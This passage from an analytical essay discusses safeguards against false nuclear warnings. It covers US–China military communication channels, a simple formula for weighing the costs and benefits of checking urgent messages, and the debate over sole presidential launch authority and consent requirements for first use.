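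Regular contact between adversaries gives officers someone to ask when a report seems strange. In Lima, Biden and Xi welcomed the return of high-level military talks, meetings on maritime safety and contacts between regional commanders, and Sullivan said Biden had stressed them as a guard against miscalculation. China had suspended several of these channels in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Contact requires few resources, but governments tend to cut it off to show anger, at the times when officers most need it.

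### What checking costs

A check that stops false messages can also delay or block true ones. Let *f* be the chance that an urgent message is false, *c* the share of false messages that a check catches, and *d* the share of true messages that it delays until they are useless. If *F* is the harm from acting on a false message and *T* the harm from missing a true one, the check is worth having when

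*f* × *c* × *F* > (1 − *f*) × *d* × *T*

Suppose a check on urgent messages catches 90 per cent of false ones but causes 10 per cent of true ones to be missed. If half of all urgent messages are false, the check is worth having unless missing a true message is more than nine times as harmful as acting on a false one. If only one in 100 is false, the check is worth having only if acting on a false message is more than 11 times as harmful as missing a true one.

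A check that suits people who handle nuclear warnings can therefore endanger an air-defence crew. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, and acting on one could start a nuclear war, so the case for checking is very strong. In a conventional war, many of the aircraft and missiles that an air-defence crew detects are real threats, and the crew may be killed if it waits to check them.

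The formula leaves out the effect of checks on deterrence. An enemy that believes checks will delay retaliation may be more willing to attack, even if that belief is wrong. This concern is central to the case for sole authority and prompt launch. A president who needs nobody's consent can still respond if other officials are dead or out of reach. If missiles can be launched promptly, an enemy planning a first strike must expect its warheads to hit empty silos. Sole authority also means that allies who rely on American protection need not wonder whether a second official would refuse, and that no unelected officer can overrule an elected president.

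Critics can reply that retaliation does not depend on speed. Submarines carry more than half of the strategic warheads that the United States has deployed, and an enemy that destroyed every silo would still face them. This reply is weaker for a country with few weapons and no secure submarines, such as North Korea, which might lose its whole arsenal if it waited. Such a government may prefer to let lower-ranking commanders fire, which gives a deceiver more people to target.

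Reformers in the United States often propose a compromise in which a president would need consent to use nuclear weapons first but not to retaliate. This would guard against a leader who wrongly believes that an enemy is about to attack, or whom a long influence campaign has persuaded to strike first. But a president who believed a false report that an attack had already begun could still order a launch without consent, because the president would sincerely consider it retaliation. To close that gap, the exemption for retaliation could apply only after a nuclear explosion on the country's territory. The United States would then have to accept that a real attack might destroy its silo-based missiles before it could fire them.
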